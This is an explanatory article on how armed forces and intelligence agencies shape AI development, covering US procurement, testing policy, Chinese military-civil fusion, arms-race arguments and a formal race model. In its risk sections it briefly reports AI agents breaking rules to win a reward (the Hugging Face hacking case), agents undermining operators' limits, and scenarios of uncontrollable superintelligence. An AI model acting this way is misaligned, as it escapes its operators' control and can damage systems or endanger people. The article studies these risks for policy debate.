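# Military and intelligence involvement in AI development, and the risk of an autonomous weapons arms race

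## How armed forces and intelligence agencies take part in AI development

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have funded artificial intelligence (AI) research since the field's early years, and they now buy, test and help secure its most powerful products. In the United States, home to most of the leading companies, the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) runs commercial AI models on its secret networks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, decides which new models need special handling before release. Critics argue that this involvement directs AI towards war and could set off an arms race, in which rivals build up arms unusually fast in response to each other. Defenders say that elected governments must be able to defend themselves, and that a state can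 secure and restrain AI better than competing companies can.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and also the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Militarisation means turning a technology's goals, funding, secrecy and users towards war. A technology can be heavily militarised without being part of a weapon. For example, a model that plans army supply routes harms nobody directly, but its developer may come to depend on military money and work under military secrecy. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system or an automated process.

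An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon uses nearly the same definition in Directive 3000.09, its policy on such weapons. Specialists classify weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of "the loop". If a human is "in the loop", the machine proposes targets and a person must approve each attack. If a human is "on the loop", the weapon attacks by itself while an operator watches and can break off the attack. If a human is "out of the loop", nobody can step in once the weapon is running. Only the last two count as autonomous under the definition. These labels describe a weapon's design, but not how much the person really decides. An operator who has ten seconds per target, and no information except what the machine supplies, is formally in the loop but has little real say in the decision.

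### ARPA and the Strategic Computing Initiative

The Pentagon created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Four years later ARPA opened an office for computing research under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who gave large, loosely supervised grants to a few universities. Much of early American AI depended on this money, especially at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon. ARPA also paid for Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could plan its own movements through rooms. The researchers largely chose their own problems and published their results. That freedom shrank after 1969, when Congress barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct relation to a military function. In 1972 the agency added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA.

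DARPA's largest early attempt to steer AI towards particular military uses was the Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993. Japan had just announced a national programme to build intelligent computers, and DARPA's managers used the rivalry to win support in Congress. They planned to spend $600 million in the first five years. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002) puts the total cost at about $1 billion.

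The plan was organized as a pyramid, with faster chips at the base, then computers with many processors working in parallel, then software for vision, speech and expert reasoning. At the top were three military applications, one for each of the main services, whose demands were supposed to drive the development of the technology below them. DARPA planned to give the Army a vehicle that could drive itself across country, the Air Force a "pilot's associate" program to advise fighter pilots in combat, and the Navy a system to help commanders manage battles at sea.

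None of the three became the machine that DARPA had promised. The vehicle followed roads near Denver at low speed, but shadows and changes in light caused errors in its vision software, and DARPA ended the project in the late 1980s. The pilot's associate worked in simulators. The Navy did install planning software at its Pacific Fleet headquarters, which was useful but far from able to understand battles. After 1987 DARPA shifted its emphasis from machine intelligence to fast computing, and the parallel computers and chip-making services it had funded outlasted the applications. In 1984 the group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility had objected that such software would fail in situations its programmers had not foreseen, and that such situations are common in war. The programme gives mixed support to the fear of militarisation, because a defence agency was able to redirect a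 whole research field within a few years, but its funding could not produce abilities that the science did not yet have.

### From Biden's memorandum to Trump's

In the following decades, internet and software companies came to spend far more on AI than any defence agency, and by the 2020s the Pentagon had to buy frontier technology of the kind it had once financed. President Joe Biden set out terms for doing so in October 2024, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judged the nearly 40-page memorandum by far the most comprehensive statement of its kind (*The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*). Biden told defence and intelligence agencies to "act decisively" in adopting AI while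 guarding against the risks, GZERO Media (2024) reported. He also made the AI Safety Institute, a civilian testing body within the Commerce Department, the companies' main point of contact in government. A companion framework barred agencies from certain uses of AI, including removing people from decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

On 5 June 2026, less than two years after NSM-25 was issued, President Donald Trump rescinded it along with "associated guidance", a phrase broad enough to cover the companion framework. He replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the administration complained that Biden's memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. Trump told agencies to adopt the most advanced models from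 several companies "without delay". He also ordered them to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, switch off, degrade or materially change a system that US forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

Observers disagreed about the direction of this change. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) took NSPM-11 and an executive order of the same week as signs of a more careful, "custodial" attitude, after the administration had largely left companies alone. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, took the opposite view. Each describes part of the policy. The administration tightened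 control over suppliers and the security of their models, but was much less specific about limits on itself. The published memorandum bars agencies from using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and requires that systems be reliable and controllable, but it doesn't ban any particular military use. Trump left the detail to agency policies, a new version of Directive 3000.09 and a classified annex, all due within 90 days.

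### Grants, venture funding and procurement

Research grants remain the gentlest way to influence AI development, because they seldom give the funding agency any power over a commercial model or the people who later use it. DARPA can still draw talented people to the problems it chooses. In its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, teams competed to build systems that find and repair software flaws, with help from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

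Venture funding reaches companies at an earlier stage. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that the Central Intelligence Agency set up in 1999, buys small stakes in start-ups and usually also pays them to adapt their products for intelligence agencies. It backed Keyhole, whose mapping software became Google Earth, and the data-analysis company Palantir. Such an investor can steer an early product towards a new group of users, and can keep some of its investments undisclosed. Investments of this size have little influence on a frontier AI company that raises billions from private investors.

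Armed forces can influence AI development through procurement, because a buyer can write its requirements into the contract. The Pentagon has bought AI for analysing drone video since it began Project Maven in 2017. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, which Biddle's outlet sued to obtain. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", and all four contracts provide for the company and the Pentagon to share information with each other. A customer that pays for prototypes, and whose staff work beside the company's engineers, can influence how the model is designed as well as who uses it.

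As a buyer, the government can also bargain over safeguards. Frontier companies publish rules on how customers may use their models, but an any-lawful-use clause lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, even one those rules forbid. A dispute over such terms led to the Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026. Military purchases may also affect the wider market. One contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations collection *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* expects purchases by governments and large firms over the next three years to determine which suppliers operate at scale for a generation.

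### Classified networks and security vetting

By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House. These networks are separate from the public internet. A company can watch for misuse, block a customer or quickly replace the model on its public service, but on a classified network it can do so only as far as its contract and security-cleared staff allow. The agency controls who uses the model and knows what they ask it, while outsiders learn little about either.

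Access to secret data can also change the model. NSPM-11 allows agencies to customise commercial systems or develop their own, and the White House ordered them to set up exchanges of data and models for common missions. A version adapted to intelligence reports may behave differently from the public version that independent researchers have examined.

Staff who handle classified work need a clearance, which in the United States normally requires citizenship, and they accept lasting limits on what they may publish. These requirements narrow the pool of candidates in a field that recruits from all over the world, but they also make theft harder. The White House told agencies to offer willing companies help with personnel checks, threat intelligence, data centre protection and joint "red-team" exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A company could hardly learn as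 much about foreign spies on its own, and access to this knowledge is the most concrete advantage that defenders of state involvement can cite.

### Testing for national-security risks

Governments test frontier models because some can do things that once took a skilled attacker. In June, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spoke of "cyber weapons" when he discussed models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Two American bodies do most of the testing: the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and the NSA's AI Security Center.

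Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs several departments to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems. It moves the main decision towards the intelligence agencies by having the director of the NSA determine, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, whom they choose together with the government. The order creates no power to require a licence.

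Testing thus gives agencies a say in when a model is released and who uses it first. It can also change the model's safeguards if the developer fixes the problems testers find. It is hard to judge how voluntary the arrangement is, because the administration finished the framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director said the agency wants access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies take part.

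The NSA defends American networks and also breaks into foreign ones, so a model that finds unknown software flaws is both a danger for it to assess and a tool it might want. The order makes the government's access subject to restrictions on use and disclosure, but only the unpublished framework would show how strict they are.

Some of the agencies' work directly concerns loss of control. CAISI, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency have issued ten voluntary practices for cases in which an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, acts without instruction and undermines the limits its operators set. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they include shutting down the behaviour, confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government. Both testing centres had by then replaced "AI" with "Super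 Intelligence" in their names, after an order of 29 September 2026, also covered in Business Standard's *US AI accord*, made this the preferred official term. Superintelligence normally means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work, but the new official names use it as a synonym for AI.

The administration has left one set of checks to the private sector. Under a voluntary accord of the same day, companies commit to internal controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. They later agreed to hire the auditor by the end of 2026 and to have the committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. No intelligence agency has a formal role in those audits.

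### Export controls and legal compulsion

Export controls limit who can obtain AI technology abroad and slow foreign competitors, but they do not change a model's design or safeguards. The Commerce Department administers them, and the Pentagon takes part in licence decisions. Since October 2022 the controls have covered the advanced chips that companies use to train frontier models. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended them to the "weights" of the most advanced closed models, the numbers that hold what a model has learned, but the Trump administration withdrew that rule in May before companies had to comply.

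The case for export controls on advanced chips rests partly on Chinese military documents. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA was seeking advanced American-designed chips and using language models trained on American processors. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the study, concluded that looser controls would help China build AI for command, surveillance and targeting. The same evidence suggests that the first two years of controls had not cut off the supply.

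The US government's strongest legal tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of other customers and demand information about industry. Biden used the power to demand information in 2023, when his executive order required developers to report any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, along with their safety test results and their measures to protect the model weights. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Lawyers disagree on whether the power to prioritize orders also lets the government force a company to retrain a model or remove its safeguards. If it does, the government could impose terms that it otherwise has to negotiate with the developer. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can already forbid inventors to disclose what is in a patent application.

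### China and Britain compared

In the United States, private companies lead AI development and the government buys from them. China's leaders have tried for decades to integrate the civilian and defence sectors through policy. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods, to help the economy and make the arms makers more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced "military-civil fusion" in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a pillar of his defence policy. Civilian technology and competition are now also meant to strengthen the armed forces. Chinese officials have used the phrase less in recent years, but *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) found no change in the aims.

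Their study is the best public evidence on how the policy works in AI. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two. Of these, 243 were "nontraditional vendors", firms that report no state ownership. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010.

| Type of supplier | Contracts won | Total known value | Average value |
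|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| State-owned enterprises | fewer than the vendors | $242.9 million | $747,340 |

Together, the private firms won the most contracts, but the state-owned ones won the largest. Eleven of the fifteen most successful bidders were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with ties to the defence sector. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of radars and drone-swarm software, won 90. iFlytek Digital, a speech-recognition firm with close links to a company that helped build the surveillance system in Xinjiang, was the only nontraditional vendor to win at least 20. The PLA published 1,039 award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of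 2024, a rise of about 20 percent (the study gives 16 percent).

These figures do not prove that fusion succeeds. McFaul and colleagues saw only public notices and could not tell whether the policy had caused the pattern. They relied on what firms disclose about their owners, and expect that many "nontraditional" vendors have hidden or informal ties to the state. Contracts with a known value also totaled only $535.5 million over two years. That is less than the combined ceiling of the Pentagon's four July 2025 contracts, although the Pentagon may not spend the full amount and the Chinese total excludes secret purchases. Private firms do seem to move faster with frontier models. They won most of the PLA contracts for tools based on models from DeepSeek, a private Chinese developer, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*.

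The American and Chinese armed forces both turn to commercial firms for AI, so their procurement looks more alike than the phrase "military-civil fusion" suggests. The two countries differ more in what a company can do when it objects. An American developer can refuse a contract, sue the government and argue its case in public. Chinese law obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and firms have no independent court in which to challenge the Communist Party.

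Britain has less bargaining power than either. Its largest frontier laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, and the government's influence comes mainly from its expertise in testing. The government created the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, under an earlier name, and placed it in the science ministry rather than the defence ministry. Developers voluntarily give the institute access to new models, often before release.

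In 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relayed a Politico report. An unnamed official said the government wanted to secure American systems first. Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. AISI's director said the institute still received other leading models early and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

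## Why state involvement might raise the risk, and why it might lower it

According to the case against military involvement in AI, military money changes what developers build, because armed forces want different things from AI than civilian customers do. Rival states notice and start programmes of their own. Each side then hurries and shortens its testing, while secrecy keeps outside experts from finding the faults. The systems also gain access to weapons and command networks, where a failure does more harm than it would in an office.

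Few people defend all of these steps. Some critics fear superintelligence, while others dismiss it as speculation and worry about unreliable software. The steps can also occur separately. Secrecy could hide faults even if no rival responded, and competition between companies could shorten testing without military involvement.

### Military demand and civilian research

Civilian and military AI use much the same methods. Software that lets a warehouse robot recognise obstacles and plan a route is close to what an armed ground vehicle needs. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) predicts that this overlap will lead governments to concentrate research money on topics with military uses and to press companies with AI expertise to take defence contracts. It cites China, where several leading universities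 contributed so much to AI weapons that the United States blacklisted them.

They also expect governments to restrict what AI researchers may publish and where they may travel, as happened to nuclear scientists. Such controls can backfire. Early in the Cold War the United States expelled Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-American rocket scientist, who went on to found China's rocket programme.

A later paper with some of the same authors, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025), proposes that universities and companies separate their civilian and military staff, models and funding, and that nobody should end up in classified work without agreeing to it. One of its authors works at the US Army War College, so the worry is not confined to opponents of the armed forces.

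Most of this is prediction, and it is probably more accurate for robotics and drones than for general-purpose models. A university laboratory may depend on one defence grant, while a frontier company has far larger sources of funding. The company may still change its usage rules to keep a customer that brings prestige and access.

### Rival states and talk of a race

Governments can enter an arms race without wanting one. In a security dilemma, what one state does to protect itself makes its rival less secure, so the rival arms too. AI makes this worse because governments cannot easily tell how good the other side's systems are. Inspectors can count missiles and aircraft, but they have no comparable way to count AI. Two states could therefore both go to war expecting to win, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).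 Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) argue that policymakers may overestimate autonomous weapons for fear of investing too little, and may even look for conflicts in which to try them out.

Belief in a race can have effects whatever the rival is doing. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They saw some basis for the rhetoric, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced its aim to lead the world in AI. But they thought people could describe the same developments in ways that encouraged cooperation.

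Ó hÉigeartaigh later took a harder line, writing that the story of a US–China race for dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He argued that the story's stronger versions circulate almost only in the West, and that many of the people who promote it stand to gain from investment or lighter regulation. He did see a real race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, but mostly among American companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research he co-wrote, describes how technology companies promoted the idea of a US–China race through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) connects the same language to the loosening of American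 AI rules.

Officials may already have agreed with the companies. *The three main doctrines* also quotes journalists who found that, in private, President Biden's senior officials always came back to China when they discussed AI. A false belief in a race can create one, as a group of British experts warned in essays covered by Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

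People disagree partly because they use "race" to describe several different contests. The PLA's contract notices and the Pentagon's purchases show that China and the United States are both buying military AI, but not that either government is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear to be. The incentives matter as much as the behaviour. A post on the AI Impacts blog points out that people may race even when the prize does not justify it, and that "we have to win" excuses endangering others only if losing would be terrible. For consumer products, it probably wouldn't be. An analysis in Lawfare finds little in the AI market that would let the first company keep its lead, but warns that a race for AI weapons could disrupt nuclear deterrence.

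### Haste and the standard of safety

New military technology is most dangerous soon after it becomes usable, before its operators have learned how it fails. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) takes this idea of a "break-in period" from earlier work by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, and adds that intense competition can push states to deploy a system before that period ends.

Shortening tests is especially risky for AI because its performance can drop sharply in conditions that differ from its training. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) imagine a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe. It may do badly in the tropics, and engineers who keep adjusting it to pass the European tests can make it worse everywhere else. Those tests would miss the problem, and soldiers would discover it in combat.

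In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that haste also changes what counts as safe enough. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They start from an older engineering practice in which a society first decides how much risk it will bear for a particular purpose. Engineers then set a threshold and must show that a particular system, in a particular setting, stays below it. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop this method during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed. Engineers now use four "safety integrity levels", the strictest of which allows a safety function to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

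Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have nothing similar for their models. The companies test general abilities and look for harmful answers, but set no numerical limit on failure for a given use. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this to certifying "vehicles" in general, whereas aviation regulators approve one aircraft design at a time. They blame talk of a race with China for making the lower standard acceptable. Their main example is the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which assessed generative AI by its capabilities and was replaced by a unit designed for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They expect the lower standard to hurt the United States, because unreliable models introduce weaknesses that an enemy can attack.

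This is good evidence that companies and safety engineers use different methods, but it doesn't show how often military models fail. The older method also may not transfer to language models. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks, but a language model has no fixed list of tasks, and nobody knows how to reliably estimate its chance of a dangerous error. Applying the old standards strictly would probably keep such models out of many military uses. Khlaaf and Myers West might welcome that, while a commander who wants the technology would see it as a reason to write new standards.

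### Secrecy

Companies keep the details of their models secret to protect their business, and armed forces classify how they use the models. Khlaaf and Myers West write that these two kinds of secrecy together make it harder for anyone independent to check the result.

Secrecy on the battlefield can grow without any official decision, because there are fewer witnesses when machines replace soldiers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn in their 2024 paper that this makes it easier to conceal war crimes and poor performance, and that hiding poor performance leads political leaders to overestimate what their weapons can do. They want journalists and independent monitors to have access to the use of advanced autonomous weapons.

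Publishing a weapon's faults would help an enemy to exploit them, and congressional committees, inspectors general and testers with clearances can still examine a classified programme. But these reviewers are few and are mostly part of the government, and they can't call on the thousands of researchers who look for faults in public models.

### Access to weapons and command systems

Autonomous weapons could make war more likely even if they never malfunctioned. Voters tolerate a war more easily when few of their own soldiers die, so an army of machines makes a war politically easier to start. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024) deliberately assume that such weapons would cause no more civilian deaths than soldiers do, and still expect more frequent wars. Better engineering makes this problem worse, because a country risks less by attacking when its machines are better. A weaker country that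 cannot kill the attacker's soldiers may turn to terrorism or assassination instead.

Systems that advise commanders pose a different danger. In 2023 Palantir demonstrated a chatbot that recommended which missiles, artillery or aircraft to send. Its performance reportedly got worse over time until someone intervened. As the data grow, commanders will depend on analysis that they cannot easily check and may trust too readily. For this reason, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) want to ban AI from issuing orders to soldiers and from deciding to launch nuclear weapons.

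Advice that looks logical may also be wrong in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who argues that an AI built to assume that its opponents are perfectly rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. They also note that the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to automate part of the decision to retaliate. A weak state that feared for its nuclear forces might be tempted to use AI in the same way.

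The most extreme version of the argument concerns loss of control over a superintelligence. After a congressional advisory commission proposed a state-led programme to build AGI, the physicist Max Tegmark called a race to build it a "suicide race" (*Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, 2024). He argued that competitors would have no time to learn how to control the system and every incentive to hand decisions to it. It might already be running military and financial systems when people discovered that they could not stop it.

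Tegmark treats it as settled that nobody could control such an AI, but researchers disagree. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that AI would seek power by 2043. They also point to the hacking of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in 2026 as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward. The argument about access doesn't depend on superintelligence. A program that ignores its limits in a civilian network can steal data or damage computers, and the same behaviour in a system with authority to fire could kill people before an operator understood what was happening.

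### The case for state involvement

Defenders of state involvement argue that elected governments should decide how the military uses AI, because they answer to voters for the use of force, whereas a company's managers answer to its owners. If a company alone chooses which military uses to allow, it settles a public question without a public mandate. Khlaaf and Myers West oppose much of what the Pentagon is doing, but their account of Starr supports this point. He held that in a democracy the technologist's task ends with measuring the risk, and that society's representatives decide how much to accept. This argument justifies public authority exercised through law, but not freedom for defence officials to act in secret.

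Leaving AI development to others is also dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, both say a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. The paper rejects their conclusion. But a country whose enemies have effective autonomous weapons cannot protect itself by refusing to study such weapons, and critics have to explain how restraint on one side would lead to restraint on the other.

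A government can protect AI models better than a company can. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute that often works for the Pentagon, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. Theft is a safety problem because whoever steals the weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer loses a lead it could have used for more testing. However, Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to erase any advantage quickly.

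Armed forces have also spent decades learning to test dangerous machines. The Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882, requires engineers to eliminate hazards where they can and reduce the rest. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force. The Pentagon pursues this through testing, operator training and robust design, rather than by having a person approve every shot. Supporters consider this approach more realistic for swarms and for defences that must react faster than people can. Khlaaf and Myers West complain largely that officials are failing to apply the military's own standards to AI, so they are arguing for more military engineering. Still, the directive has gaps. Simmons-Edler and colleagues observe that it does not define how much a model must change before the Pentagon has to retest it, which is a serious omission because developers keep updating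 the software.

Finally, a government could reduce the number of competitors and slow the rest down. A company that pauses alone loses ground to the others, but a state can make all its companies pause together. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a single national project might pause development. The project would define in advance which risks require a halt, and both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency stop. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model. The leaders could still abandon the race if they found they couldn't build AGI safely. She takes no position on whether to create such a project, and warns that a careless one could be worse than the present arrangement.

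A government's power to slow AI development is useful only if the government wants to use it. Officials who took over AI development to beat China would have a strong reason to keep going. Their power also has technical limits. Export controls on advanced chips, for example, do little to hold back drones, which need much less computing power. Simmons-Edler and colleagues calculated in 2024 that the processor in one advanced American drone, the V-Bat, had about one forty-eighth of the performance that would have triggered US export limits at the time.

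### Why slow adoption might weaken both arguments

Both sides assume that armed forces will adopt AI quickly enough to matter, which sceptics doubt. In 2001 Congress told the Pentagon to make a third of its deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and a third of its ground combat vehicles by 2015. The Pentagon missed both targets. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre among those who stress that even brilliant inventions must go through procurement, production and training. Fearon also thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent opponent.

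If militaries adopt AI slowly, a sudden arms race would be less likely, but so would the state soon taking charge of AI safety. However, the sceptics' best examples of slow adoption are vehicles and aircraft, which take years to design and build. Software spreads faster, as the Pentagon's quick agreements to bring commercial models onto its classified networks suggest. Staff officers can start relying on a language model long before factories deliver a new weapon, so command and planning may change sooner than weapons.

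### The Armstrong–Bostrom–Shulman race model

If governments take over AI development, there may be fewer competitors, but they may also be more hostile to each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which both changes affect the risk. The model covers teams in general and does not distinguish companies from states.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each also chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *μ* is large, capability largely decides who wins, and a team gains little by taking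 fewer precautions.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity", or how much worse it considers a rival's success than its own. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All *n* teams then face the same choice, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A Nash equilibrium is a safety level at which no team would gain by changing its own level alone. To find it, let one team reduce its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*.

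- **The gain.** The team's chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. A win is worth *s* to it, because its AI works with probability *s*. A rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the expected gain is *ε* × *se*/*μ*.
- **The cost.** The team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail by *ε*. The expected cost is *ε*/*n*.

At equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*. Rearranging gives the formula in the paper:

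*s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*)

Safety cannot exceed 1, so when *μ* is at least *n* × *e*, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*n* × *e*).

If *μ* = 1 and five companies have an enmity of 0.4, then *n* × *e* = 2, so *s* = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If governments then replace the companies with two national projects, each of which sees the other's victory as being as bad as a disaster, *n* falls to 2 and *e* rises to 1. The chance of disaster is still 50 percent, because the number of teams fell by a factor of 2.5 and enmity rose by the same factor, leaving *n* × *e* unchanged.

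The result is sensitive to the levels of enmity assumed. If enmity between the national projects were only 0.6, the chance of disaster would fall to about 17 percent. If the companies had started with an enmity of 0.3, their risk would have been about 33 percent, and the change to two fully hostile projects would have raised it to 50 percent. Merging teams therefore lowers the risk only if enmity grows by a smaller factor than the number of teams shrinks.

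Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Putting the same two examples into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Five companies, enmity 0.4 | Two national projects, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 68% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 60% | 67% |

In this model, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to take risks. When all teams know all capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 then allows a safety level of 0.75 at an enmity of 0.4, but only 0.3 at an enmity of 1. This supports the defenders' wish to prevent theft, since a stolen AI model wipes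 out the lead. It also supports the critics' fear of militarisation, since the same lead allows less safety when the rivals are more hostile. Keeping capabilities secret from rivals could also reduce the risk, though according to the paper such secrecy can damage the trust needed for an agreement.

Nobody can measure enmity or *μ* for real companies and states, so the percentages are not forecasts. The paper lists several simplifications: all teams are equally hostile to each other, none has partial or uncertain information about capabilities, and the race goes straight to its equilibrium instead of developing over time. In a 2023 TIME article, Katja Grace named other factors that a simple picture of a race leaves out, including how much a slower pace improves safety and how far one side's safety work protects everyone.

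The model omits other things that matter for state involvement. Its teams can always make their AI completely safe by going slowly, whereas a real government might take every known precaution and still not know how to control its AI. The model includes no authority that can impose a common safety level. It also has no outside experts, so it cannot be used to test the complaint that classification hides faults from them. Only the winner can cause a disaster, and only when the race ends, so the model excludes accidents with weapons that armies deploy during the race.

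### Evidence for and against each claim

Most claims on both sides predict something that historians or reporters can observe. No case yet shows what would happen if people lost control of an AI more capable than themselves. The nearest evidence comes from automated defences that acted on false information and from experiments with language models.

| Claim | Cases that test it | What would support it |
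|---|---|---|
| Military demand changes what developers build | Project Maven; the Pentagon's contracts with frontier companies | Developers change a product or its rules of use for a military customer |
| Rivals respond to each other | The missile gap; the Soviet biological weapons programme; drones in Ukraine, the United States and China | One state's decisions follow from its beliefs about the other |
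| Haste shortens testing | The Manhattan Project; current drone programmes | Officials skip checks and cite the enemy's progress |
| Secrecy hides faults | The Manhattan Project; the Soviet biological weapons programme | Insiders know of dangers that outsiders have no chance to correct |
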